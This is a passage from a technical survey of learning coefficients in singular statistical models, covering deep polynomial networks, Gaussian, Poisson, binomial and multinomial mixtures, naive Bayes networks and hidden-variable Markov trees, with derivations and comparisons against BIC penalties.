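All twelve exact values equal 3/(4D), where D = 1 + q + … + q^(L−1). The paper reports this as a pattern, but we can derive it for every L and q. Multiplying W by t multiplies the output by t^D. Because a² and b² cannot be negative, the output is the zero function only when W = 0. K is therefore equivalent to ‖W‖^(2D), the D-th power of K for a single layer. A single layer has λ = 3/4, as calculated above, and raising K to the power D divides λ by D.

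In this network λ falls towards zero as layers are added, whereas in a linear network with separate weights it levels off. This decrease depends on the true function being zero. If the true function is nonzero and the derivative has rank 2 at every true parameter, the argument behind Graziani's first theorem gives λ = 1 at any depth.

SGLD underestimates λ in every case, by 10% with one layer and by 75% with five layers and q = 2. With two layers, its estimate is also lower for q = 3 than for q = 4, although the exact value is higher for q = 3. The step size is probably too small for the deeper networks, where K is extremely flat near the origin. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one step size throughout, so better tuning might reduce the errors.

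The algorithm took about 0.05 seconds for one layer and 220 seconds for five layers with q = 2, compared with seven to ten minutes for each sampling run. With four layers and q = 3, the algorithm took almost 20 minutes and the sampler about eight, although the two ran on different computers. Expanding K as a polynomial takes much of the algorithm's time for deeper networks.

For three or more parameters, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm that avoids a full resolution of singularities. The complex threshold is easier to compute because it follows from the largest root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, which existing software can calculate. The real threshold also corresponds to one of the roots, but there is no known way to tell which. In a larger model, the two-parameter algorithm can still give the exact coefficient for any two weights with the others fixed, if K is equivalent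 to a polynomial in those two weights.

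## Gaussian and Poisson mixtures

A mixture model describes data from several groups when nobody has recorded which group each observation came from. Its density is

a₁f(x|b₁) + … + a_H f(x|b_H),

where f is a fixed family of distributions, such as the normal or the Poisson, and b_k contains the p parameters of component k. The weights a_k are non-negative and sum to 1, so the model has d = pH + H − 1 parameters. The true distribution has the same form, with H0 different components and positive weights. Until the last part of this section, normal components have variance 1 in every direction, and only their means are unknown.

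A redundant component leaves the mixture distribution unchanged in two cases. If its weight is zero, its parameters can take any values. If its parameters equal those of a true component, the two can share that component's weight in any proportion. The same two cases exist for redundant tanh units, but their output weights can be negative. Because mixture weights can't be negative, λ grows faster with H for mixtures.

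### Two components and a true standard normal

In the smallest example, the model is (1 − a)N(0, 1) + aN(b, 1) and the true distribution is N(0, 1). To find K, let q be the true density and R the ratio of the model's density to q. Let g_s = a₁b₁^s + … + a_H b_H^s be the weighted sum of the s-th powers of the means. For a true N(0, 1), expanding R in Hermite polynomials gives

∫ q(x)(R(x) − 1)² dx = g₁²/1! + g₂²/2! + g₃²/3! + …,

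and K is equivalent to this sum if the means are bounded. Here g_s = ab^s, so the sum is a²(e^(b²) − 1), and K is equivalent to a²b². Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as for a single redundant tanh unit.

Now let both means vary, so that the model is (1 − a)N(b₁, 1) + aN(b₂, 1) and d/2 = 3/2. The first sum g₁ is the overall mean μ. The second is μ² + a(1 − a)(b₁ − b₂)², and all later sums are combinations of these two. By the ideal rule, K is equivalent to

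μ² + a²(1 − a)²(b₁ − b₂)⁴.

The first term contributes 1/2. The second contributes 1/4, because the gap between the means appears to the fourth power. The total is λ = 3/4, with m = 1. In the smaller model, moving b away from 0 shifts the overall mean, so K grows like b². In this model, the other mean can move the opposite way and keep the overall mean at 0, so K grows only like the fourth power of the gap.

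Where the second component has zero weight and a mean other than 0, K rises quadratically in a and in b₁, so the local coefficient is 1. The posterior therefore puts more mass near coinciding means than near zero weight, but only by a factor of order n^(1/4). At n = 1000 this factor is 5.6, ignoring constants that depend on the prior.

### A simple upper bound

Half the codimension of a set of true parameters is an upper bound on λ, a rule that Kurumadani takes from Watanabe. In a mixture, we can give H0 components their true parameters and weights and set the redundant weights to zero. This fixes pH0 component parameters and all H − 1 free weights, so

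λ ≤ (pH0 + H − 1)/2.

Each redundant component with p parameters adds 1/2 to this bound, regardless of p, but adds (p + 1)/2 to d/2. For two normal components and a true distribution of N(0, 1), the bound is 1. This is higher than the exact value of 3/4 because the bound is derived only from the case where redundant components have zero weight.

Yamazaki and Watanabe published upper bounds for mixture models in 2003, and Aoyagi lists their paper among several that gave only bounds. Later exact results show that, with non-negative weights and known variances, the simple bound is exact in two or more dimensions and too high by 1/4 for each redundant component in one dimension.

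### Why non-negative weights matter

Suppose we fit a mixture of H normal components to data from N(0, 1). The second sum, g₂ = a₁b₁² + … + a_H b_H², has no negative terms, so if no mean is larger than B in absolute value, then |g_s| ≤ B^(s−2)g₂ for s ≥ 3. Hence K is equivalent to g₁² + g₂².

At least one component has a weight of 1/H or more. Let this be the first component, and use g₁ as a coordinate in place of b₁. If g₁ and the other terms of g₂ are small, then a₁b₁² is small too, and we can drop it. K is then equivalent to

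g₁² + a₂²b₂⁴ + … + a_H²b_H⁴.

The first square contributes 1/2 and each of the other terms contributes 1/4, so λ = (H + 1)/4 and m = 1. Each redundant component therefore adds 1/4 to λ.

If weights could be negative, components could cancel one another. In the combination

3N(t, 1) − 3N(2t, 1) + N(3t, 1),

the weights sum to 1, g₁ and g₂ are both zero, and g₃ is 6t³. K is therefore of order t⁶. For t below about 0.53 the combination is positive everywhere, so it is a genuine probability density. More components can cancel more of the sums, and λ grows only like √(H/2).

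Aoyagi's 2010 formula for one-dimensional normal mixtures is exact for this larger model, since she requires only that the weights sum to 1. The singularities are of the Vandermonde type, and for H0 = 1 the values are those of a network with exp(x) − 1 units. The table compares them with the values for non-negative weights:

| H | λ, non-negative weights | λ, weights of either sign | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
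| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.167 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.333 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 25.25 | 6.821 | 99.5 |

For H ≥ 4, Aoyagi's formula is too low for an ordinary mixture. With ten components and n = 1000, it gives a penalty of about 11.9 after subtracting log log n for its multiplicity of 2. The penalty for non-negative weights is about 19.0, and the BIC penalty is 65.6.

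For a general H0, let h = H − H0 + 1, which is the number of components at one true mean when all the redundant components share it. Let k be the largest integer with k² + k ≤ 2h. Aoyagi's theorem then gives

λ = H0 − 1 + (k² + k + 2h)/(4k + 4).

### Poisson mixtures

A Poisson mixture describes counts, such as the number of calls a company receives per hour on different kinds of day. A component with mean b gives the count x probability e^(−b)b^x/x!. In p dimensions, each component has p independent Poisson counts, each with its own mean.

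Aoyagi solved the case H0 = 1. Sato and Watanabe (2019), in *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity*, then found the exact coefficient for every H0:

λ = (3H0 + H − 2)/4 in one dimension,
λ = (pH0 + H − 1)/2 in p ≥ 2 dimensions.

They had already published both formulas as upper bounds in 2018, so the new proof had to supply matching lower bounds. In one dimension it has three steps:

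1. Replace K with a finite sum of squares. The factors e^(−b) and 1/x! do not affect λ, so the conditions are that Σ a_k b_k^x has its true value for x = 0, 1, …, H + H0 − 1.
2. Near a true parameter, group the components that have the same mean. As in tanh networks, the groups' coefficients add.
3. Simplify each group using the fact that its weights are non-negative. In a group away from every true mean, the weights cannot cancel, so each must be zero and contributes 1/2. In a group at a true mean, each redundant component contributes 1/4, as in the case H0 = 1.

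If C redundant components copy true ones and Z have zero weight elsewhere, the lower bound on the local coefficient is

H0 − 1/2 + C/4 + Z/2.

The learning coefficient λ is smallest when every redundant component is a copy of a true one. For a model with four components and a true distribution with two, this gives λ = 2, compared with d/2 = 3.5.

The third step would fail with negative weights. The proof otherwise uses only the sums of powers, so the Poisson formulas also hold for ordinary normal mixtures with variance 1. Their means can be negative, but adding a large enough constant to every mean makes them all positive without changing λ.

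### Several dimensions

In p dimensions, a redundant component with weight a and mean b near a true mean b* adds a²‖b − b*‖⁴ to K. The weight has coefficient 1/2 and the p coordinates of the mean have coefficient p/4, so the component adds the smaller of the two to the learning coefficient. The smaller value comes from the component coinciding with a true one in one dimension, and from its weight vanishing in three or more dimensions.

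In two dimensions, each redundant component adds 1/2 to λ under either option and raises the multiplicity by 1, so m = H − H0 + 1. For three components and one true component in the plane, λ = 2, compared with d/2 = 4, and m = 3.

Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, find the same choice between 1/2 and p/4 for two-component multinomial mixtures. All these values hold for a positive, bounded prior density. A Dirichlet prior on the weights can change how much a zero weight contributes to the learning coefficient.

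The results for known variances are:

| Source | Dimension p | Weights | λ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi | 1 | either sign | H0 − 1 + (k² + k + 2h)/(4k + 4) | exact |
| Aoyagi | 2 or more | either sign | (pH0 + H − 1)/2 | upper bound |
| Sato and Watanabe | 1 | non-negative | (3H0 + H − 2)/4 | exact |
| Sato and Watanabe | 2 or more | non-negative | (pH0 + H − 1)/2 | exact |

Aoyagi's conjecture that her 2010 bounds are exact fails for mixtures with weights of either sign, as it does for tanh networks. For five components in the plane and a true standard normal, the bound is 3. We can estimate the volume where K < ε by placing all five means within about ε^(1/6) of the origin, which contributes 10/6 to the volume's exponent. The sums of third and higher order are then at most about √ε. The two first-order sums must be smaller by a further factor of ε^(1/3), which adds 2/3, and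 the three second-order sums by a further factor of ε^(1/6), which adds 3/6. The total is 17/6, which is less than 3.

### When K is not analytic

Watanabe's free energy formula assumes that K is analytic, but for a normal mixture it may not be, as Watanabe, Yamazaki and Aoyagi reported in 2004. In the model (1 − a)N(0, 1) + aN(b, 1), the density ratio is

R = 1 + a(e^(bx − b²/2) − 1).

Expanding −log R in powers of a and averaging over x gives the coefficients that a power series for K would have. For b ≠ 0 they grow like e^(j(j−1)b²/2)/j, so the series diverges for every a ≠ 0. At b = 1, the tenth coefficient is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸. K also cannot be extended to negative a, because the density would then be negative for some x.

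Sato and Watanabe use a remedy that dates from the same 2004 work. Since the average of R − 1 under the true distribution is zero,

K = ∫ q(x) S(R(x)) (R(x) − 1)² dx, where S(R) = (R − 1 − log R)/(R − 1)².

For counts, the integral becomes a sum. The factor S is positive but unbounded as R approaches zero. Replacing S with a function M(x) that is at least as large for every parameter in the domain avoids this problem and gives an upper bound on K. In a Poisson mixture, −log R grows at most linearly with the counts, so M can be linear in them. Sato and Watanabe prove that the resulting bound is analytic.

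Using only finitely many counts gives a lower bound on K. On this finite set, S stays above a positive constant, so K is at least a constant multiple of the sum of squared errors in the probabilities. If the set is large enough, the upper and lower bounds have the same λ and m, and these are the values in the free energy. The same replacement works for normal components with variance 1, because −log R then grows at most linearly with |x|.

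The theorem for non-analytic K is about the free energy, so Sato and Watanabe's formula λ/n for the expected error needs a further assumption, as with ReLU networks.

### Unknown variances

Neither Aoyagi's theorem nor Sato and Watanabe's covers normal mixtures whose variances are also unknown. In these mixtures the variances must be bounded away from zero, because a component centred on one observation could otherwise make the likelihood arbitrarily large. In one dimension each component has p = 2 parameters, and the simple bound is (2H0 + H − 1)/2.

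For two components and a true N(0, 1), we can show that this bound is exact. Let x₁ and x₂ be the errors in the overall mean and variance, and let δ be the difference between the two means. Let η be the difference between the two variances plus a suitable multiple of δ². The third and fourth moments then make K equivalent to

x₁² + x₂² + a²(δ²η² + η⁴ + δ⁸)

near the point where a, δ and η are zero. The diagonal meets the Newton polygon of the bracket at its corner (2, 2), so the bracket has coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2. The factor a² also has coefficient 1/2, which raises the multiplicity to 3. With the two squares, the total is 3/2. No other true parameter has a lower coefficient, so λ = 3/2 and m = 3, while d/2 = 5/2.

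With three components and the same true distribution, the simple bound is 2, but λ is at most 15/8. This tighter bound comes from restricting the means to within about ε^(1/8) of 0 and the variances to within about ε^(1/4) of 1, which contributes 3/8 + 3/4 = 9/8 to the exponent. Once the lower moments are correct, the error in the s-th moment is of order ε^(s/8), so moments from the fourth onwards need no further restriction. Making the errors in the first three as small as √ε adds 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8, for a total of 15/8.

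Non-negative weights no longer prevent cancellation here. Spreading the means apart increases the overall variance, but smaller component variances can compensate for it.

When the variances are unknown, the remedy for non-analytic K may also fail to apply, because it requires the average of R² to be finite. For a true N(0, 1), this average is infinite whenever a component with positive weight has a variance of 2 or more. If a redundant component has variance v > 2 and its weight a approaches zero, K falls like a^(v/(v−1)), up to a logarithmic factor. For v = 3 this is a^(3/2), so the weight contributes 2/3 to the local coefficient instead of 1/2. These points do not determine the global λ in the two-component example, because points with smaller variances have a lower coefficient.

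## Binomial and multinomial mixtures

Suppose a box holds H kinds of coin. For each observation, someone draws a coin at random, tosses it T times and records only the number of heads. These counts follow a binomial mixture, in which component k has weight a_k and probability of heads b_k. The model has d = 2H − 1 parameters. Unlike a Poisson count, the number of heads has only T + 1 possible values, and their probabilities add up to 1. The data can therefore determine at most T numbers, however many components the model has.

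With T = 1, the only such number is the overall probability of heads, a₁b₁ + … + a_H b_H. The distribution depends only on this sum, and K rises quadratically as the sum moves away from its true value. So λ = 1/2 for any H, while d/2 is 9.5 for ten coins.

In 2010, Yamazaki, Aoyagi and Watanabe applied Newton diagrams, which generalize the Newton polygons used in the section on polynomial networks, to binomial mixtures. Sato and Watanabe cite this work for introducing toric modification, which resolves singularities using coordinate changes read from the diagram. In 2024, Kurumadani found an upper bound on the learning coefficient of binomial mixtures that can be computed using only derivatives of the log-likelihood.

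### When T/2 is an upper limit

With T trials, the data determine the sums g_s = a₁b₁^s + … + a_H b_H^s for s = 1, …, T. If every outcome has positive true probability, then K is equivalent to the sum of the squared errors in these T sums, by Lin's rule for finitely many outcomes. A model with a free probability for each outcome has λ = T/2, so we might expect λ ≤ T/2 for every mixture.

This limit holds if there is an interior true parameter where the prior is positive and small changes in the parameters can move all T sums independently. The errors in the sums can then serve as coordinates, K is a sum of T squares, and the local coefficient is T/2. The sums can move independently when the Fisher information matrix has rank T. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes in the parameters alter the distribution to first order.

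A parameter with J different success probabilities, all with positive weight, has rank 2J − 1 or T, whichever is smaller. The 2J − 1 counts the J success probabilities and the J − 1 weights that can vary freely. If the true distribution needs H0 > T/2 components, every true parameter has at least H0 different success probabilities and therefore rank T, so λ = T/2 and m = 1 for every H ≥ H0. For example, when the data come from two different coins and T = 2, λ = 1 for any model with at least two components.

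If H0 ≤ T/2, the data determine the true success probabilities and their weights uniquely. The rank is then at most 2H0 − 1, which is less than T, and λ can exceed T/2.

### Kurumadani's formula

Most true parameters are non-singular, which means that the true parameters around them form a smooth set. Let c be the codimension of this set and ρ the rank of the Fisher information matrix. In ρ of the c directions away from the set, the log-likelihood ratio changes to first order. Suppose that in the other c − ρ directions it changes only at order ν, so that K responds at order 2ν. Kurumadani proves that the local coefficient is

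ρ/2 + (c − ρ)/(2ν), with multiplicity 1.

Each first-order direction contributes 1/2, and each remaining direction contributes 1 divided by the order of K's leading term in that direction. The formula requires coordinates in which the order-ν effect is nonzero in every remaining direction and linearly independent of the first-order effects.

The proof uses ν successive blow-ups. In the decisive chart, the ρ first-order coordinates gain a factor u^ν and the others a factor u. K has the factor u^(2ν), and the Jacobian is u^(νρ + c − ρ − 1), which gives the ratio above. When ν = 1, the formula reduces to c/2, the usual value for a smooth set. Otherwise it is lower, so it improves on the bound of half the codimension.

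Kurumadani's *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) gives an earlier version of the formula, which applies to isolated true parameters, such as those of a mixture with fixed weights. When the weights can vary, a whole set of parameters may give the true distribution. The later paper handles this case by treating the coordinates along the set as constants.

Kurumadani illustrates this with two tosses of a coin and two components, whose weights are ½ − τ and ½ + τ. The true distribution is that of a fair coin. In suitable coordinates,

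K = (1 − 2τ)²u² + 8[(1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ)]²v⁴ + higher-order terms.

Here u is proportional to the error in the overall probability of heads, and v is the second component's deviation from ½. When u = v = 0, both components are fair coins and τ has no effect. So c = 2, ρ = 1 and ν = 2, and the local coefficient is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

### The value for binomial mixtures

To get a general bound, we give H0 − 1 components their true success probabilities and weights. The other H − H0 + 1 components all take the last true success probability and share its weight. We can divide that weight among them freely, so the true parameters nearby form a smooth set of dimension H − H0 and codimension c = H + H0 − 1.

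The H0 success probabilities and H0 − 1 of the weights have first-order effects, so ρ = 2H0 − 1. The remaining H − H0 directions separate components that share a success probability. If their average stays fixed, spreading them apart changes the distribution only at second order, so ν = 2. The formula gives

λ ≤ (2H0 − 1)/2 + (H − H0)/4 = (3H0 + H − 2)/4.

The second-order effect must also be linearly independent of the first-order ones. Kurumadani proves this for H0 ≤ T/2 by showing that a determinant is nonzero whenever the true success probabilities are distinct.

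His bound equals Sato and Watanabe's exact value for Poisson mixtures. Kurumadani points out that it is also exact for binomial mixtures if the parameter domain excludes zero weights. The formula does not apply where a component has zero weight and its success probability equals a true one, because the true parameters do not form a smooth set there.

For a flat prior, we can show that the bound is exact on the whole domain, provided the true success probabilities b₁*, …, b_H0* lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let

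P(b) = (b − b₁*)² ⋯ (b − b_H0*)².

This polynomial has degree 2H0 ≤ T and is zero at every true success probability. The sum a₁P(b₁) + … + a_H P(b_H) is therefore a combination of the errors in g₁, …, g_T. The terms of this sum are nonnegative and cannot cancel, so when K is small, each component must have a small weight or a success probability close to a true one.

K is then equivalent to the same sum of squares as in a Poisson mixture, so λ equals Kurumadani's bound.

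For H0 = 1, the values for any T ≥ 2 are:

| H | λ | Half the codimension | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

With five components and n = 1000, the penalty λ log n is about 10.4, whereas the parameter count would give 31.1. A published theorem by Watanabe and Watanabe confirms that λ = 3/4 for H = 2.

When H0 = 1, the first two sums determine λ, so additional tosses do not change it. Fixing the weights at positive values does not change it either, because the true parameter is then unique and Kurumadani's formula with c = H, ρ = 1 and ν = 2 again gives λ = (H + 1)/4.

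### A simpler truth can cost more

These are the values of λ for four tosses. No distribution of this kind needs more than three components when T = 4.

| H | H0 = 1 | H0 = 2 | H0 = 3 | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.75 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 2 | 9.5 |

For a three-component model, λ is lower when the true distribution is simpler. For a ten-component model, λ is lowest when the true distribution needs three components. When the true distribution needs only one or two, λ keeps rising with H and eventually exceeds T/2 = 2.

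A single binomial distribution has the smallest variance of all binomial mixtures with the same mean. A mixture can reproduce it only if every component with appreciable weight has nearly the same success probability, so each additional component adds another condition. When the true distribution needs three components, changes in the other components can offset an error in one. Additional components then add only directions in which the parameters can change without changing the distribution.

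A flat prior on the parameters of a ten-component mixture puts little mass near any single binomial distribution. In this case, the mixture has a larger penalty (λ = 2.75) than a model with a free probability for each of the five outcomes (λ = 2).

### Two multinomial components with a Dirichlet prior

A multinomial distribution describes how often each of L categories occurs in T trials, such as T rolls of a die. The binomial is the case L = 2. Watanabe and Watanabe study a mixture of two multinomials with weights a and 1 − a, where T ≥ 2. The mixture has d = 2L − 1 parameters. The true distribution is a single multinomial in which every category has positive probability.

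The prior on the category probabilities is positive and bounded, and the weights have a Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to a^(φ−1)(1 − a)^(φ−1). It is flat for φ = 1, favours weights near 0 and 1 for φ < 1, and favours more equal weights for φ > 1. Watanabe and Watanabe find

λ = (L − 1)/2 + the smaller of φ/2 and (L − 1)/4.

The multiplicity m is 2 if φ = (L − 1)/2 and 1 otherwise.

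By symmetry, we can let a be the smaller weight. Their proof uses a recursion to express all the outcome probabilities through a short list of polynomials, and shows that K is equivalent to

δ₁² + … + δ_(L−1)² + a²(β₁⁴ + … + β_(L−1)⁴).

The δ's are errors in the mixture's overall category probabilities, and the β's are deviations of the lighter component's category probabilities from the true ones. The δ's contribute (L − 1)/2. The last term is a product, so it contributes the smaller of φ/2, from the weight, and (L − 1)/4, from the category probabilities.

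K is infinite at parameters where some outcome has probability zero. Watanabe and Watanabe use Sanov's theorem, which bounds the probability of unusual samples, to show that excluding a neighbourhood of these parameters does not affect the leading terms of the generalization error.

The table gives λ for several values of φ. An asterisk marks the cases with m = 2.

| L | Critical φ | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 | d/2 |
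|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5* | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3* | 4.5 |

As φ grows, λ rises with slope 1/2 until φ reaches (L − 1)/2, and then stays at 3(L − 1)/4. Watanabe and Watanabe call the change at φ = (L − 1)/2 a phase transition, because the posterior changes abruptly there in the limit of large n.

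Below the critical value, the posterior concentrates where one component has a weight of order 1/√n. That component can have almost any category probabilities, since it hardly affects the distribution. Above the critical value, both components keep appreciable weight, and their category probabilities differ from the true ones by about n^(−1/4). At the critical value, neither arrangement dominates by a power of n, so m = 2.

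An analyst who counts the components with appreciable weight would therefore tend to find one group when φ is below the critical value and two when φ is above it.

In their discussion of the transition, Watanabe and Watanabe give the coefficient below the critical value as φ/2, which omits the term (L − 1)/2 from their theorem. They report no numerical check of the theorem, but it agrees with an earlier result by Matsuda and Watanabe, who found λ = 3/2 for L = 3 and a positive, bounded prior. Matsuda and Watanabe used a weighted blow-up, similar to the rational blow-up in the section on tanh networks.

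### More than two components

Watanabe and Watanabe leave multinomial mixtures with more than two components to future work. Sato and Watanabe's results for Poisson mixtures suggest that each redundant component should contribute the same amount, and we can verify this when each observation contains enough trials.

Suppose that T ≥ 2H0 and that every true category probability is positive. For P(b), we now take the product of the squared distances from b to the H0 true vectors of category probabilities. P still has degree 2H0, so the data determine its weighted sum over the components, and again no terms can cancel. With the same Dirichlet parameter φ for every weight,

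λ = (H0·L − 1)/2 + (H − H0) × the smaller of φ/2 and (L − 1)/4.

The first term is half the parameter count of a mixture with no redundant components. The critical value of φ remains (L − 1)/2. At that value m = H − H0 + 1, and at all other values m = 1.

Suppose we fit five components to data from one six-sided die, with at least two rolls per observation. The critical value is then φ = 2.5, and d/2 = 14.5.

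| φ | λ | m | Penalty at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 31.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1 | 51.8 |

The penalties leave out the bounded term. BIC would give about 100.2 in every row, because the parameter count does not depend on the prior.

This derivation fails with fewer than 2H0 trials because the sum of P is no longer available. It also does not cover mixtures of several binary features with one observation of each, because the data then contain no information about the square of a single feature's probability.

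## Bayesian networks and Boltzmann machines with hidden units

A Bayesian network describes the joint distribution of several variables with a directed graph. Each variable has a probability table that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and the joint probability is the product of the matching table entries. If some variables are hidden, meaning unobserved, the distribution of the observed variables is the sum of the joint probability over all values of the hidden ones.

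BIC is valid for networks of discrete variables without hidden nodes. Hidden nodes make a network singular, because a hidden node can lose its influence on the observed variables in several ways.

### One hidden class

In the naive Bayes model, one hidden class is the parent of every observed feature, and the features are independent within each class. For example, the class may be an undiagnosed disease and the features may be M symptoms, each present or absent. With two classes, the parameters are the probability t of the first class and the probabilities a_i and b_i of feature i in the first and second class, for a total of d = 2M + 1 parameters.

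The formulas for multinomial mixtures do not cover this two-component mixture. Rusakov and Geiger (2005), in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks*, found the exact values. For M ≥ 3 they are:

| True distribution | λ | λ for M = 10 | Penalty at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more features depend on the class | (2M + 1)/2 | 10.5 | 72.5 |
| Exactly two features depend on the class | (2M − 1)/2 | 9.5 | 65.6 |
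| All features are independent | (M + 1)/2 | 5.5 | 38.0 |

The multiplicity is 1 in every row. A class that affects only one feature creates no dependence between features, so this case belongs in the last row.

The theorem requires that the prior stay between two positive constants and that every combination of features have positive true probability. Rusakov and Geiger also assume that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities from some sample size on, which they concede never happens in practice. Watanabe's free energy formula gives the same λ and m without this assumption.

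### Counting means and covariances

All three values follow from a change of coordinates. Let μ_i = ta_i + (1 − t)b_i be the mean of feature i, and let δ_i = a_i − b_i be the difference between its probabilities in the two classes. The covariance of features i and j is

t(1 − t)δ_iδ_j,

and the third central moment of features i, j and k is t(1 − t)(1 − 2t)δ_iδ_jδ_k. Rusakov and Geiger show that K is equivalent to the sum of the squared errors in the means and in moments of this kind.

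Suppose first that at least three features depend on the class. For any three of them, the three pairwise covariances and the third moment determine t and the three differences, up to swapping the names of the classes. The covariance of any other feature with one of these three then determines that other feature's difference. The data therefore determine all 2M + 1 parameters, and λ = d/2.

If only features 1 and 2 depend on the class, the parameters must match M means and one covariance, and the other M − 2 differences must be zero. These are 2M − 1 conditions. Two directions remain free, because many combinations of t, δ₁ and δ₂ give the same covariance.

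If all features are independent, every covariance must be zero. The higher moments are multiples of the covariances, so by the ideal rule K is equivalent to

x₁² + … + x_M² + t²(1 − t)² × (the sum of δ_i²δ_j² over all pairs),

where the x's are the errors in the means. These contribute M/2. The last term is a product, so it contributes the smaller of the coefficients of its two factors. The factor t²(1 − t)² has coefficient 1/2, because one class can have probability zero.

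For the other factor with M = 3, we blow up the point where all three differences are zero. Setting δ₁ = u, δ₂ = uv and δ₃ = uw gives

u⁴(v² + w² + v²w²),

with Jacobian u², so the ratio for u is 3/4. A second blow-up, at v = w = 0, gives the ratio 2/2 = 1. The coefficient is therefore 3/4. For general M, the two ratios are M/4 and (M − 1)/2, and M/4 is the smaller for M ≥ 3.

Since M/4 is greater than 1/2 for M ≥ 3, the total is M/2 + 1/2. The posterior concentrates where one class has almost no probability, and that class can then have any symptoms. Poisson and normal mixtures in three or more dimensions behave the same way.

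With two features, the last term is the squared covariance, t²(1 − t)²δ₁²δ₂². The covariance is zero if one class has probability zero or if either feature has the same probability in both classes. Each of these three conditions has coefficient 1/2, so λ = 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 and m = 3 when the features are independent. When they are dependent, λ is still 3/2 but m = 1. At n = 1000, the penalty without its bounded term is about 6.5 for independent features and 10.4 for dependent ones. With a single feature, the data determine only its mean, and λ = 1/2.

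### Why parameter counts fail

It is tempting to look for a way of counting parameters that gives the right penalty without a resolution of singularities. Rusakov and Geiger try three such rules, and each fails in at least one case:

| Half of this count | Two features dependent | All independent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the smaller network that generated the data | (M + 3)/2 | (M + 1)/2 |
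| d minus the redundant parameters of that smaller network | (2M − 1)/2 | M |
| Largest rank of the derivative at a true parameter | (2M − 1)/2 | (2M − 1)/2 |
| Correct λ | (2M − 1)/2 | (M + 1)/2 |

The third rule is close to the proposal in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Directed Networks with Hidden Variables* (2013), which replaces d in BIC with the rank of the derivative at the best-fitting parameter. When the features are independent, infinitely many parameters fit best, and the rank can be M, M + 1 or 2M − 1 depending on which one is used. The correct count is the middle value, M + 1.

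These differences matter when an analyst tests whether hidden classes exist. Suppose the alternative is a model of ten independent features without a class, which has λ = 5. If the features are independent, the penalty for the two-class model should be larger by ½ log n, or about 3.5 at n = 1000. Under BIC, it is larger by 38.0. Both penalties favour the simpler model, so BIC gives the right answer in this case. But if the features depend weakly on a class, selecting the two-class model under BIC takes far more evidence than it should.

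The exact formulas are also hardest to use when the dependence is weak. In the table, λ = 10.5 whenever at least three features depend on the class, however slightly. Rusakov and Geiger warn that this formula has very large errors when the observed frequencies are close to those of independent features. They call for an approximation that holds uniformly near such points, but do not derive one.

### Missing links

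Rusakov and Geiger also allow the class to be linked to only J of the M features, so that d = M + J + 1. For J ≥ 3, λ depends on how many of these links the true distribution uses:

| Links used | λ |
|---|---|
| Three or more | (M + J + 1)/2 |
| Two | (M + J − 1)/2 |
| None or one | (M + 1)/2 |

In the last row, λ does not depend on J. Once a class has probability zero, further links to it cost nothing.

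A model with more parameters can therefore have the smaller penalty. With six features, a model with three links, all in use, has d = 10 and λ = 5. A model with four links, only two of them in use, has d = 11 and λ = 4.5. Rusakov and Geiger construct a case with six features in which two models fit equally well, but BIC selects the one with fewer parameters and the corrected penalty selects the other. Neither model in their example contains the true distribution, so they are applying the formula outside the setting of exact representation.

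*Automated Analytic Asymptotic Evaluation of the Marginal Likelihood for Latent Models* (Rusakov and Geiger, 2012) presents two algorithms that derive the asymptotic formula for other networks with hidden nodes.

### Trees with many hidden nodes

*An Asymptotic Behaviour of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2011) extends the naive Bayes result to trees whose inner nodes are hidden binary variables and whose leaves are observed ones. Biologists use such models for evolution, with living species as the leaves and their ancestors as the inner nodes. All arrows point away from a root node, and the model has one parameter for the root and two for each edge. Naive Bayes is the special case where the tree is a star with the class at its centre.

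Let the effect of an edge from u to v be the probability that v = 1 when u = 1, minus the probability that v = 1 when u = 0. The covariance of two leaves is the variance of the highest node on the path between them, multiplied by the effects of all the edges on the path. This covariance is zero if any of those edges has effect zero or if the highest node is constant.

The preprint *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* shows that, for a given rooted tree, the pattern of zero covariances between the leaves determines λ. Its formula covers trees in which every inner node has three neighbours. Such a tree with M leaves has M − 2 inner nodes and d = 4M − 5 parameters.

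To apply the formula, we delete every edge that lies only on paths between uncorrelated leaves. Let ℓ₂ be the number of inner nodes that keep two edges and ℓ₃ the number that keep three. The other inner nodes keep none. Then

λ = (3M + ℓ₂ + 5ℓ₃)/4,

minus 1/4 if the root loses all its edges while each of its neighbours is a leaf or keeps at least two. If all leaves are correlated, ℓ₃ = M − 2 and the formula gives d/2.

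The means of the leaves contribute M/2 to this total. The parts of the tree that still connect correlated leaves contribute 1/2 for each further condition, as in naive Bayes. The deleted edges form groups, joined at the inner nodes that have lost all their edges, and a group with L ends contributes L/4. A single deleted edge has two ends and contributes 1/2, because its effect must be zero.

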